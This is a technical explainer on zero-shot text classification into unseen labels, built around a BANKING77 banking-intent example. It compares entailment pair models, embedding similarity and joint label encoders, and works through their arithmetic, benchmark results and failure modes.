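# Zero-Shot Text Classification with Unseen Labels: How Embedding, Pairwise and Prompted Models Generalise and Fail

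## What it means to classify into labels never seen in training

Text classification assigns a text to one of several categories, or labels. Email programs use it to separate spam from ordinary mail, and banks use it to identify what help-desk customers want. To build a classifier, developers normally collect a few thousand texts, pay people to mark each one with its correct label, and train a model on the marked examples. Zero-shot text classification does without those examples. A user gives the model a text and a list of labels, some or all of which were not in its training data, and the model has to pick the right one.

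A bank gives a convenient example. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, released BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer messages that each carry one of 77 intents (an intent is the thing the customer wants done or explained). One of the messages runs: "I thought my topup was all done but now the money is gone again". Suppose a classifier must choose among five intents for it, with names from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BANKING77*:

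- top_up_reverted
- top_up_failed
- card_arrival
- exchange_rate
- lost_or_stolen_card

The correct label is top_up_reverted, because the payment into the account went through and was then reversed. The label top_up_failed is for payments that never went through. Matching words can't distinguish the two, since the message contains neither "reverted" nor "failed", and "topup" fits both. The other three labels are easy to rule out.

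### Why an ordinary classifier has no score for a new label

The usual recipe has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of general text, typically by predicting missing words or the next word. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on marked examples of one task. The pretrained model turns a text x into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers (a vector) arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Call that vector f(x). On top of it sits a small final layer, the head, which holds one vector of learned weights w_j for each class j. The score for class j is

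score_j = w_j · f(x),

which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The class with the highest score wins.

With enough examples, this works well. Casanueva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on the full BANKING77 training set and got 93.66% of test messages right. With only ten examples per intent, accuracy was 83.42%.

If the bank starts offering mortgages, it may add a 78th intent, mortgage_application. The head is a table with 77 rows, so it has no row to multiply f(x) by for the new intent. In *CAST*, Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026) write that an image classifier's head "contains no row" for a class absent from training. The developers could retrain with the longer label list or write a rule that maps old labels onto new ones, but Clarke, Heng and colleagues (2023) call both impractical in *Label Agnostic Pre-training for Zero-shot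 Text Classification*.

Adding an empty row would not help, because the head never used the label's name. In the BANKING77 files, the message "I am still waiting on my card?" is labelled 11, and a separate list maps 11 to card_arrival. Replacing the names with nonsense syllables would not change the trained classifier's performance. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) makes this its main criticism of conventional classifiers, which treat labels as indices with no meaning from which a model could generalise.

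*Flexible Job Classification with Zero-Shot Learning* (Lake, 2022) tested classifiers on job advertisements from the recruitment site Indeed, sorted into 911 occupations. It scored them by macro-AP, which measures how near the top the correct advertisements come when all are ranked for an occupation, averaged over occupations (1 is perfect). An ordinary classifier trained on 2,500 advertisements covering about half the occupations scored 0.249 over the full list. A model that read each advertisement together with a written description of the occupation scored 0.553 from the same data. On the 478 occupations missing from its training data, this model scored 0.534, slightly above the 0.523 of an ordinary classifier trained on at least three advertisements for each. The lead reversed when both kinds of model had at least five training advertisements for every occupation, with the ordinary classifier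 scoring 0.635 and the other 0.613.

### The label's words as an input

Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, state the task compactly. Let x be the text and T = {t_1, ..., t_K} the label set, which the user supplies at the moment of use. The classifier is a function F that returns one member of the set:

t̂ = F(x, T), with t̂ in T.

The number of labels, K, can change from one text to the next. An ordinary classifier has its labels built into its weights, whereas here the label set T is an input to the function F, like the text x. Because T comes with no examples, it supplies only the wording of each label, which may be a bare name or a full definition. F must therefore replace the fixed vector w_j for each label with something computed from that wording.

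Heyden and colleagues take the classes that already have rows in an image classifier's head, fit a linear map from the classes' written descriptions to their rows, and apply the map to a new class's description to produce the missing row. By their derivation, if part of the new description points in a direction that no seen class's description shares, the map sends that part to zero, so it doesn't affect the new row. A broadly pretrained model has learned from far more than a few dozen classes, but it too can use a label only as far as its earlier training covers what the label means.

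The list of labels is closed, as *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies, so a classifier cannot answer "none of these" unless that option is on the list. Detecting that a text belongs to no known class is a separate problem, which *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) classes as open-set learning. Some applications need several labels per text, so *Knowledge Graph-Enhanced Zero-Shot Topic Classification* (2026) defines a function that returns a subset of the list, possibly an empty one. The labels must also be meaningful. Maheshwari and Raina exclude tasks such as grading a text from 1 to 5, where the label "4" gives almost no indication of which texts deserve it.

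The idea is older than today's language models. Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, called it "dataless classification". They treated every Wikipedia article as a concept and represented a text as a weighted list of the articles in which its words occur. They represented each label name in the same way, then picked the label whose list was closest to the text's. On ten two-way choices between internet discussion groups (baseball or politics, for instance), this got 85.29% right with no training examples, against 71.71% for a simple classifier trained on ten examples. Comparing only the words shared by text and label gave 65.73%, so more than half of the gain over guessing came from the Wikipedia knowledge. The choices were easy, though, and the trained classifier reached 92.41% with a hundred examples.

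Chang and colleagues also gave a short argument for why a label's name can be enough. Suppose each class has an ideal point, and every document lies nearer to its own class's point than to any other by at least a margin γ. If the vector of each label name is less than η away from its class's ideal point, each of the two distances in a comparison is off by at most η, so the nearest name is still the right one as long as η is no more than γ/2. Approximate names are therefore enough when classes lie far apart. For top_up_reverted and top_up_failed the margin is small, and a slightly misleading name can change the decision. Chang and colleagues had to repair some names, for example expanding "mac" to "macintosh apple".

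Song and Roth's *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* extended the method to categories arranged in a tree. Yin and colleagues then replaced the comparison of concept lists with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

### Three tests that go by one name

Papers that report "zero-shot" results do not all run the same test, and the differences are large enough to change what a score means.

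The mildest test uses a new dataset with familiar labels. For example, a model may be trained on one collection of news stories and tested on another with similar topics. In *Familiarity*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person or organisation. For some of the large machine-generated training sets then in use, more than 80% of the entity types in the "zero-shot" test also appeared in training. They trained one architecture on five such sets. The three with heavy overlap gave F1 scores between 0.551 and 0.585 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two gave 0.287 and 0.380. The sets also differed in other ways, so overlap may not explain the whole gap. But the models consistently scored higher on types that occurred in training, with one exception for rarely mentioned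 types.

Exact matching of label names will miss some labels that the training data effectively covered. *GoLLIE* (2023), which presents a model for extracting information from text, counts "country" as a seen label because "geopolitical entity" was in the training data. Text classifiers also depend on overlap with the training labels, and Clarke and colleagues saw the weakest transfer on datasets whose label words overlapped least.

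The generalised zero-shot setting is a harder test, in which new labels compete with seen ones for the same texts. A bank faces this when it adds an intent to a working system. *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested the setting with images. One method, trained on 40 animal species, classified pictures of ten unseen species with 70.1% accuracy when it could choose only among those ten. When it could choose among all 50 species, accuracy on the same pictures fell to 0.3%, while accuracy on the seen species stayed at 67.3%. Nearly all the unseen animals were labelled as seen species. The scoring functions for the seen classes had never been trained on pictures of the new species as counterexamples, so they had not learned to give such pictures low scores. Chao and colleagues reduced the problem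 by subtracting a constant from every seen class's score, which lowered accuracy on the seen classes somewhat. If a bank's classifier has trained on top_up_failed and top_up_reverted is added later, it will probably label many top_up_reverted messages as top_up_failed.

The third test supplies a new label set, with no task-specific training data for any label. Yin and colleagues call it "label-fully-unseen" and argue that it is closest to real use, where nobody knows in advance whether the next labels will be topics, emotions or kinds of emergency. Pretraining is harder to control, however. Aarab (2026) acknowledges in *BTZSC* that the pretraining text of some models, which their makers often document only in part, may include the public test datasets. "Unseen" can therefore only mean that a label had no examples in the task training data. The label's words must have appeared in pretraining,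 or the model could not interpret them.

### Four ways to handle the bank's message

Current systems differ mainly in what they read together:

- Embedding scoring turns the message into one vector and each of the five intents into another, and picks the intent with the closest vector.
- A pair model reads the message next to "top up reverted", returns a score, does the same for the other four intents, and the highest score wins.
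- Label-list prompting puts the message and all five intents into one prompt and has a generative language model pick one.
- A joint label encoder takes in all five intents at once and scores each of them in a single pass, without generating any text.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the correct label. It can look healthy while a classifier fails completely on a rare label. Take 100 invented messages to the bank, and a classifier that gets everything right except that it files all five reverted top-ups under top_up_failed:

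| Intent | Messages | Filed here | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| card_arrival | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| exchange_rate | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lost_or_stolen_card | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| top_up_failed | 5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| top_up_reverted | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of messages filed under an intent that belong there (0 by convention if no messages are filed there), and recall is the share of an intent's messages that the classifier found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy here is 95%. Macro-F1, the plain average of the last column, is 3.67 / 5, or 0.73. Aarab uses macro-F1 as the main measure for comparing models because it weights every class equally, regardless of its size.

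Recall at k is the share of messages whose correct label is among the model's k highest-ranked guesses. If top_up_reverted came second for all five misfiled messages, recall at 1 is 95% and recall at 2 is 100%. The measure suits long label lists, where the first step only has to produce a shortlist. ZSR@100, or zero-shot recall, is the share of correct unseen labels that appear in a model's top 100. Yin and colleagues warn that recall at k does not show whether a system can really predict unseen labels. The invented classifier, for example, would in that case have 100% recall at 2 even though it never answers top_up_reverted.

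BANKING77's labels also contain errors. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, flagged over 1,400 of the 10,003 training messages (14%) as possibly mislabelled, with both top-up intents among the most affected. For example, one message asking how long a card will take is labelled card_arrival, and another is labelled card_delivery_estimate. Removing the flagged messages raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.2% to 92.4%, though part of that gain probably comes from testing on the cleaned data, which had lost many of its hardest messages. If the test messages contain similar errors, a difference of a point or two between systems on BANKING77 means little.

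### What a classifier of this kind needs

A model that classifies into unseen labels must know what the labels mean, because their wording is all it gets. It must also score every label with the same rule, because a classifier with separate weights for each class has no weights for a label it never saw in training.

Whether a model must consider the alternative labels is more contested. Maheshwari and Raina argue that it must interpret each label in the context of the whole set, because the best category often depends on what else is available. In the bank's list, for example, top_up_failed fits the customer's message reasonably well if top_up_reverted is not an option, but it has a narrower meaning when both are present. A model that scores each label separately gives top_up_failed the same score in either case. How much this reduces accuracy is an empirical question.

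A model that reads all the labels together in a prompt should give the same answer whatever their order. Maheshwari and Raina include this order invariance in the task definition and report that generative language models tend to violate it.

A pair model also needs more computation as the label list grows, because it runs once per label. One message takes five runs with the short list and 77 with the bank's full list. With Lake's occupations, each advertisement would take 911 runs.

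## Scoring one text-label pair at a time: entailment models

Textual entailment is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. For example, the premise "The EU has betrayed its partners during the negotiations on Sunday" entails the hypothesis "The EU is not trustworthy" (Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2023, *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*). Researchers have built collections of hundreds of thousands of premise-hypothesis pairs, mostly by giving people a premise and asking them to write a hypothesis that is clearly true, clearly false or undecided. A model trained on these pairs can judge any two sentences, and Yin and colleagues used this to classify texts.

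### From label to hypothesis

A template turns each label into a sentence. Yin and colleagues used "this text is about ..." for topics, "this text expresses ..." for emotions and "the people there need ..." for emergencies. The text to be classified serves as the premise. With the topic template, the five intents for the bank's message ("I thought my topup was all done but now the money is gone again") become five hypotheses. The model receives the message and one hypothesis as a single sequence, with a marker between them, and returns two numbers: a_k for entailment and b_k for non-entailment. The entailment probability for label t_k is

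p_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a_k) + exp(b_k)),

and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability:

t̂ = the t_k with the largest p_k.

With invented scores, the bank's message might come out like this:

| Hypothesis: "This text is about ..." | a_k | b_k | p_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| a reverted top-up | 1.2 | -1.1 | 0.91 |
| a failed top-up | 1.0 | -1.0 | 0.88 |
| the arrival of a card | -1.7 | 1.8 | 0.03 |
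| a lost or stolen card | -1.9 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| the exchange rate | -2.3 | 2.3 | 0.01 |

The probabilities add up to 1.85 because each row is a separate yes-or-no judgement. The correct intent scores highest, by 0.03. If a text can have several labels, the classifier keeps every label with an entailment probability above 0.5, which here would be both top-up intents.

### What the model gains from reading the pair, and what it pays

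BERT and its successors are transformers, networks that work out what each word means from the other words in the same sequence. In every layer, the new vector for word i is a weighted sum over all words j,

new_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j,

where v_j is a vector for word j and the weights α_ij, which add up to 1, depend on how well words i and j match. This operation is called attention. When the message and the hypothesis share a sequence, the vector for "reverted" can draw on "all done" and "gone again", and the vector for "failed" can draw on the same words and arrive at a different result. An embedding model, by contrast, has to fix the message's vector without access to the label.

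Emotion labels show why this can matter. Yin and colleagues cite the text "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", whose correct label is fear. No word in it is close in meaning to "fear", so a reader has to infer the emotion from the situation. On their emotion data, a method that compared sums of word vectors scored 6.9 (F1 weighted by class size, out of 100). Entailment models did better but still poorly, scoring between 12.6 and 24.7 depending on their training data.

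An entailment model needs a separate pass for every label because attention mixes the label into the message's representation, so the model cannot compute that representation once and reuse it. Classifying the 13,083 messages in BANKING77 against its 77 intents takes 13,083 × 77 passes, or about a million, while an ordinary classifier needs 13,083. Running pairs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

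Laurer and colleagues list this as an inherent limitation of the method, but add that an entailment model with around a hundred million parameters (trained weights) still takes less compute to run than a generative model with several billion. That holds for short lists of labels. By parameter count alone, though, 77 passes through a model of that size take about as much compute as one pass through a model with 7.7 billion parameters, so most of the advantage is gone for a list as long as the bank's.

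### The 2019 experiments

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on three entailment collections: MNLI, a large general one; FEVER, which pairs factual claims with evidence; and the much smaller RTE. They merged the "undecided" and "false" pairs into one non-entailment class. They tested the models on Yahoo Answers questions on ten topics, on texts expressing one of nine emotions or none, and on reports that might describe one or more of eleven emergency situations, such as a need for shelter or water.

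In the fully-unseen setting the models had no classification data for any of these tasks. Topic scores are accuracies, and the others are weighted F1:

| Method | Topic | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most frequent label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Sums of word vectors | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Wikipedia concept lists (Chang and colleagues' method) | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| BERT trained to match Wikipedia articles to their categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
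| BERT trained on MNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| The three entailment models combined | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

The combined model had the best total, but on topics it scored below the pair model trained on Wikipedia categories, whose training task is much closer to topic classification. The three entailment collections also gave very different results, and none was best throughout.

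Yin and colleagues tested the partly-unseen setting by fine-tuning on half of a task's labels and testing on all of them, then swapping the halves. They compared the MNLI model with a BERT pair model that had the same fine-tuning but no prior entailment training. On topics, the plain pair model got 72.6% right for seen labels and 44.3% for unseen ones in one split, and 80.6% and 34.9% in the other. The model with entailment training got 70.9% and 52.1% in the first split, and 77.3% and 45.3% in the second. Entailment training therefore lowered accuracy by two or three points on seen labels and raised it by eight to ten on unseen ones.

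Averaged over the two splits, the MNLI model's accuracy on unseen topics was 48.7%, against 37.9% for the same model with no topic data. Fine-tuning on five topics therefore seems to have helped with the other five. Part of the gain may come from a penalty on seen labels, similar to the constant that Chao and colleagues subtracted in their image experiments. A seen label was chosen only if its probability exceeded the best unseen label's by 0.05. Yin and colleagues set this margin using development data that included the unseen labels. For this reason, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, consider the split unfit for any claim about unseen labels.

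### Does entailment training do the work?

Ma and colleagues tested the three released models on Yin and colleagues' tasks and three more: news topics (AG News, four classes), film-review sentiment (SST-2, two classes) and voice-assistant commands (Snips, seven classes). They also tested unmodified BERT, which had no entailment training but whose pretraining included next-sentence prediction, the task of deciding whether one passage follows another in running text. They gave BERT the hypothesis followed by the text and picked the label with the highest "next sentence" score.

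The unmodified model scored 53.1% on Yahoo topics, 79.7% on film reviews and 81.3% on voice commands, compared with 49.1%, 71.7% and 77.6% for the best entailment models. On news topics, the unmodified model tied with the FEVER model at 78.3%. Entailment training was ahead only on emotions and situations, where every system did badly. Ma and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on entailment data weakened BERT's existing ability to judge topical fit. The unmodified model also reads text and label together, so the result is evidence against the entailment data but not against the pair format.

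Ma and colleagues also trained BERT on MNLI five times with different random seeds and settings. All five models scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on held-out entailment pairs, but their accuracy ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on Yahoo topics and from 50.0% to 77.7% on AG News. Entailment accuracy is therefore almost no use for choosing a good classifier. When they chose each model by its accuracy on half of the Yahoo topics, results on the other half fell in a much narrower range, from 44.2% to 51.7%, but this method requires labelled examples of the task.

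Another test shuffled the words of each input at random. On AG News, accuracy did not drop for any model, and between 83% and 91% of the predictions stayed the same. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models may be relying on shallow word patterns. News topics are weak evidence for this, since the words in any order are often enough to recognise a sports story. On film reviews, where order matters more, shuffling lowered the MNLI model's accuracy by 6.4 points and the FEVER model's by 9.5. The RTE model's accuracy did not drop there, but it was already close to chance, at 52.5% on a two-way choice. Word order is essential for the bank's message, because "all done but now gone" and "gone but now all done" should get different intent labels.

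The FEVER model failed to match a request to rate an essay "a zero" with the hypothesis "I want to rate a book", giving it a probability of 0.140. Replacing "zero" with "one" raised the probability to 0.627 and made the prediction correct. In FEVER's training pairs, "zero" occurs 407 times with refuted claims and 122 times with supported ones, so the model had probably learned to treat the word as a sign of non-entailment.

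Ma and colleagues then tried three published methods for reducing entailment models' reliance on word overlap. All three raised accuracy on a test designed to detect that reliance, from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3%. Accuracy also rose on film reviews and on the two tasks with very low scores, but none of the methods raised it on Yahoo topics, news topics or voice commands. *LIME* (2022) reports that self-training, in which a model continues training on its own predictions for unlabelled texts, removes much of the instability. Self-training needs texts from the task but no labels.

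### Training the pair model on classification data

The entailment collections were not written for classification, and few of their hypotheses look like "This text is about economy". This mismatch also appears in Ma and colleagues' results. To address it, Laurer and colleagues recast 28 classification datasets as entailment and added them to about 885,000 pairs from five entailment collections. The 28 datasets have 387 classes in total and cover sentiment, emotions, intents, toxicity, topics and more.

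The conversion takes three steps:

1. For each class, write a hypothesis in everyday language, based on the instructions given to the dataset's annotators. For app reviews, one of them is "This app review text expresses positive sentiment".
2. Pair each training text with the hypothesis for its correct class and mark the pair as entailment.
3. Pair the same text with one randomly chosen wrong hypothesis from the same dataset and mark the pair as non-entailment.

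They removed about 17% of the texts as probably mislabelled, and kept at most 500 texts per class and 5,000 per dataset. That left 51,731 texts, a small addition to the entailment pairs. In their experience, having diverse and clean data matters more than having a lot of it.

To test on unseen tasks, Laurer and colleagues trained 28 versions of DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT, each with one classification dataset left out, and tested each version on that dataset. On average, their balanced accuracy (the average of the recall for each class) was 9.4% higher than that of a model trained on entailment pairs alone. The entailment-only model did better on a few datasets. They attribute this to the added tasks making the model predict some classes too often or too rarely.

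The design holds out a dataset but not necessarily its labels. Aarab, whose benchmark draws on the same pool, lists five collections of reviews sorted into positive and negative, so when one is left out, the others can still teach the model the same two labels. For those datasets this is the mild kind of zero-shot test, and the 9.4% average mixes them with harder cases. Even so, the experiment shows that varied fine-tuning can improve results on datasets the model has never seen, whereas Ma and colleagues had found that entailment data alone often made results worse. However, Aarab found in 2026 that entailment models had reached a plateau and that rerankers were ahead of them. *ConEntail* (2022) had earlier taken a similar approach, training on 47 classification datasets and testing on nine others.

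A pair model can also be trained without entailment data. Halder, Akbik and colleagues (2020), in *Task-Aware Representation of Sentences for Generic Text Classification*, present TARS, a BERT model that reads a label followed by a text and returns True or False. For a task with M classes, each training text yields one True pair and M - 1 False pairs. At prediction time, the model picks the label with the most confident True. Because the True/False output is the same for every task, a developer can reuse the whole model on a new label set, including the final layer, which an ordinary classifier would have to replace. Training takes M times as much computation as for an ordinary classifier. Laurer and colleagues avoid most of this by sampling a single wrong label per text.

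Halder and colleagues trained TARS on one dataset and tested it on another without further training. When trained on Wikipedia-based entity categories and tested on the four AG News topics, it reached 52.4% accuracy. When trained on AG News and tested on the 14 entity categories, it reached 51.2%. When trained on product-review ratings and tested on AG News, it reached 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. TARS's accuracy on new labels therefore depends heavily on how similar the training task is to the new one.

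They also tested a small version of the bank's problem, adding a new label to a working system. They trained on 1,000 texts from the entity categories, leaving out every example of the class "animal", and then added "animal" to the 13 seen classes as a possible label. F1 for "animal" was 0.60. The model recognised a sunbird as an animal but labelled a moth and a ground beetle "plant", the nearest label it had trained on. With four examples of the new class, F1 rose to 0.96, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary BERT classifier given the same four examples. With a hundred examples, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98.

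### The methods on software developers' texts

Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, compared 18 zero-shot models on seven collections of texts by developers and app users. The task was to sort each text by sentiment, in most collections into positive, negative or neutral. These are the macro-F1 scores on four of the collections, with the plain label names:

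| Model | API reviews | GitHub comments | Jira comments | Stack Overflow posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted with the labels | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeBERTa-v3, trained on entailment | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| TARS | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa trained on the sentiment of tweets, used for embeddings | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

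GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first overall across the seven collections, and most of the entailment models tied for second with the tweet model. The tweet model had already been trained on sentiment, so it is hardly zero-shot, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from early 2024 and is far behind current generative models. The ranking is therefore less informative than the pattern in the entailment row.

The entailment model does very well on the Jira comments, which are all either positive or negative, and much worse wherever "neutral" is an option. Of the 68 test texts that all the zero-shot models got wrong, 44 had the label neutral. One likely reason is that a neutral text rarely contains anything that implies it is neutral. Alfayez and Binkhonain also attribute about 60% of the 68 errors to subjective annotation.

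They also fine-tuned five ordinary classifiers on 80% of each collection. On GitHub comments, these classifiers scored 0.92 to 0.94, while the entailment models scored 0.55 to 0.58 on the same test texts. The entailment models did better on a collection of 201 chat messages, scoring 0.77 to 0.90 against 0.38 to 0.84 for the fine-tuned classifiers, but that test set had only 21 messages.

### How the wording of the hypothesis changes the answer

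Alfayez and Binkhonain repeated the comparison with seven wordings for each label. The table shows macro-F1 for four of them, using app reviews as the example (the wordings named the type of text in each collection):

| Wording of "positive" | DeBERTa, GitHub | DeBERTa, Stack Overflow | TARS, GitHub | TARS, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| "A positive app review" | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
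| "An app review with positive sentiment" | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| "An app review with" 26 synonyms from ChatGPT, such as "glee" and "zest" | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

A short phrase naming the kind of text raised the entailment model's score by 0.11 to 0.18, but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.84 on the Jira comments. TARS did best with the shortest labels, perhaps because Halder and colleagues had trained it on short ones. Both models did very badly with the long list of synonyms. A text that expresses mild satisfaction doesn't entail glee, jubilation and ecstasy, so a model that read the hypothesis strictly would reject the label.

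Longer descriptions also hurt accuracy in the 2019 experiments. When Yin and colleagues replaced label names with dictionary definitions, such as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition" for "sports", the RTE model's accuracy on topics fell from 44.9% to 14.5%, and the other two models' accuracy also fell sharply. Small changes in wording can matter too. On film reviews, Ma and colleagues' MNLI model got 67.5% with "The movie is great" and "The movie is terrible", 75.8% with "good" and "bad", and 78.3% with "The person feels good" and "The person feels bad". They point out that "great" is much more frequent than "terrible" in the entailment collections, and that the models tended to mistake negative reviews for positive ones. No rule predicts the best wording for a given model and task, and finding it by trial takes labelled examples.

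### Two labels that both fit

The invented scores for the bank's message were 0.91 for top_up_reverted and 0.88 for top_up_failed. Dividing each by the total of 1.85 gives 0.49 and 0.48, which look more like scores for competing options, but the order doesn't change and the margin is still narrow. A change of wording can shift a score by much more than the original 0.03 lead. "This text is about a top-up that did not work" could easily score above 0.91, since a customer whose money has disappeared would probably agree with it.

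Sometimes every label scores low instead. Ma and colleagues gave the MNLI model a request to reserve somewhere nearby for a party of four. The hypothesis "I want to book a restaurant" got a probability of only 0.012, because the request never mentions a restaurant, and the label for adding a song to a playlist won with 0.017. Replacing "restaurant" with "place" raised the probability to 0.918. The model was right to reject "restaurant" under strict entailment, but a classifier has to choose the best-fitting label, even if the text doesn't strictly entail it. Models can also accept too many labels. On the emergency reports, the FEVER model and the unmodified BERT accepted six to eight situations per text on average, when the correct number was about one.

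Training can teach a pair model to separate two similar labels only if it pairs texts of one with the name of the other. Entailment collections contain no such pairs for top_up_reverted and top_up_failed. Laurer and colleagues' recipe, which includes BANKING77, contains very few. It uses at most 5,000 messages across 77 intents, or about 65 per intent, and pairs each message with one of 76 wrong hypotheses at random. On average, fewer than one message about a reverted top-up will be paired with "failed". TARS pairs every message with every wrong label, so it would train on all 65 of these pairs, but it would need 77 times the training computation of an ordinary classifier.

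## Comparing text and label as vectors: embedding similarity

A pair model has to read the message again for every label. Embedding scoring avoids this by using an encoder, a network that turns a text into one vector, to process the message and each label name separately. A fixed formula then compares the message vector with each label vector. The encoder is usually a transformer, which produces one vector per word, and a common way to get a single vector is to average them.

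The formula is cosine similarity, which Hu, Khosmood and Edalat (2024), in *Exploring Description-Augmented Dataless Intent Classification*, use in the standard form:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

t̂ = the t_k with the largest cos(f(x), f(t_k)).

Here |a| is the length of the vector a. Dividing by the lengths makes the score depend only on the directions of the two vectors, so it runs from -1 (opposite) to 1 (same direction). The bank's classifier would encode its intent names once and store the vectors. For each message, it would compute a vector, take the cosine between that vector and every stored one, and return the intent with the highest score.

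Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder turns the bank's message into (3, 2, 1), which has length √14, or 3.74. All the vectors here are invented:

| Label | Vector | Dot product with message | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| top_up_reverted | (3, 2, 0) | 13 | 0.96 |
| top_up_failed | (3, 1, 0) | 11 | 0.93 |
| lost_or_stolen_card | (0, 2, 3) | 7 | 0.52 |
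| card_arrival | (0, 1, 3) | 5 | 0.42 |
| exchange_rate | (1, -2, 1) | 0 | 0.00 |

The right intent has the highest similarity, but the two top-up labels have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, so a small change in the message vector can change which one ranks first. If the vector's second number were 1 instead of 2, top_up_failed would rank first, by 0.95 to 0.92.

Cosine similarities are not probabilities, and their scale differs between models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports that E5 encoders gave cosines between 0.6 and 1 to sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated. This matters for systems that assign every label above a cosine threshold, as *Zero-Shot Multi-Label Classification of Bangla Documents* (2025) does, because a threshold that suits one encoder can accept every label with another. Picking a single label depends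 only on the ranking, so the scale doesn't affect it.

### Why it is cheap

An embedding model classifies all 13,083 messages in BANKING77 with 13,160 passes through the encoder, one per message and one per intent, while a pair model needs about a million. Comparing the vectors adds very little computation. With vectors of 768 numbers, the dot products between a message and 77 intents take about 59,000 multiplications, far fewer than a single pass through a network with a hundred million parameters. Adding a new intent such as mortgage_application takes one pass over its name. Systems with long label lists therefore often use embeddings as a first filter, even if another model makes the final choice.

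### How contrastive training produces the vectors

An encoder pretrained only to predict missing words has no particular reason to place a message near the name of its intent. Contrastive training gives it one. The training data consist of pairs of texts that belong together, such as a search query q_i and the passage d_i that answers it. A batch contains many pairs, and the passages of the other pairs serve as wrong answers for q_i. The usual loss, known as InfoNCE, is

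loss_i = -log [ exp(cos(q_i, d_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(q_i, d_j)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over all passages in the batch and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right passage, and training changes the encoder to raise it.

With the message as the query, the five labels as the passages and τ set to 0.1, the invented cosines above give the right label a share of 0.57, top_up_failed 0.42, and the other three labels 0.01 between them. The loss pushes each wrong passage away from the query in proportion to its share, so nearly all the push falls on top_up_failed. The encoder therefore learns most from wrong passages that score close to the right one, provided they appear in the same batch. The names of two similar bank intents probably rarely appear together in a batch of general web data.

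Lake used the same principle on job advertisements. Each matching pair of advertisement and occupation competed against eight wrong occupations and four wrong advertisements.

### GILE and earlier joint models

Before general-purpose embedding models became common, researchers trained the comparison between text and label directly on classification data. In the simplest version, h is the document's vector, e_j is the average of the word vectors in label j's description, and a learned table of numbers W translates between the two:

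score_j = e_j · (W h).

Nothing in W depends on how many labels there are, so the formula gives a score to a label that training never included. Pappas and Henderson (2018), in *GILE*, had two main complaints about such models: they could capture only linear relations between texts and labels, and they were worse than ordinary classifiers on the labels seen in training. GILE first passes both vectors through a learned layer,

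h' = σ(V h + b_v) and e'_j = σ(e_j U + b_u),

where σ is a nonlinear function (here, one that sets negative numbers to zero). It then multiplies h' and e'_j number by number, and one weight vector w, shared by all labels, turns the product into a score.

Pappas and Henderson tested it on biomedical articles, each of which carries about 11 subject headings out of some 26,000. They trained on 6.7 million articles up to 2004 and tested on 4.9 million later ones. The scores are average precision in percent, with the headings ranked for each article:

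| Model | Seen headings | Unseen headings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 42.37 | no score possible |
| AiTextML, an earlier joint model | 32.78 | 2.66 |
| Simple translation by W, same text encoder as GILE | 41.91 | 10.55 |
| GILE | 44.39 | 12.95 |
| GILE with the learned layer on the label side only | 40.81 | 14.71 |

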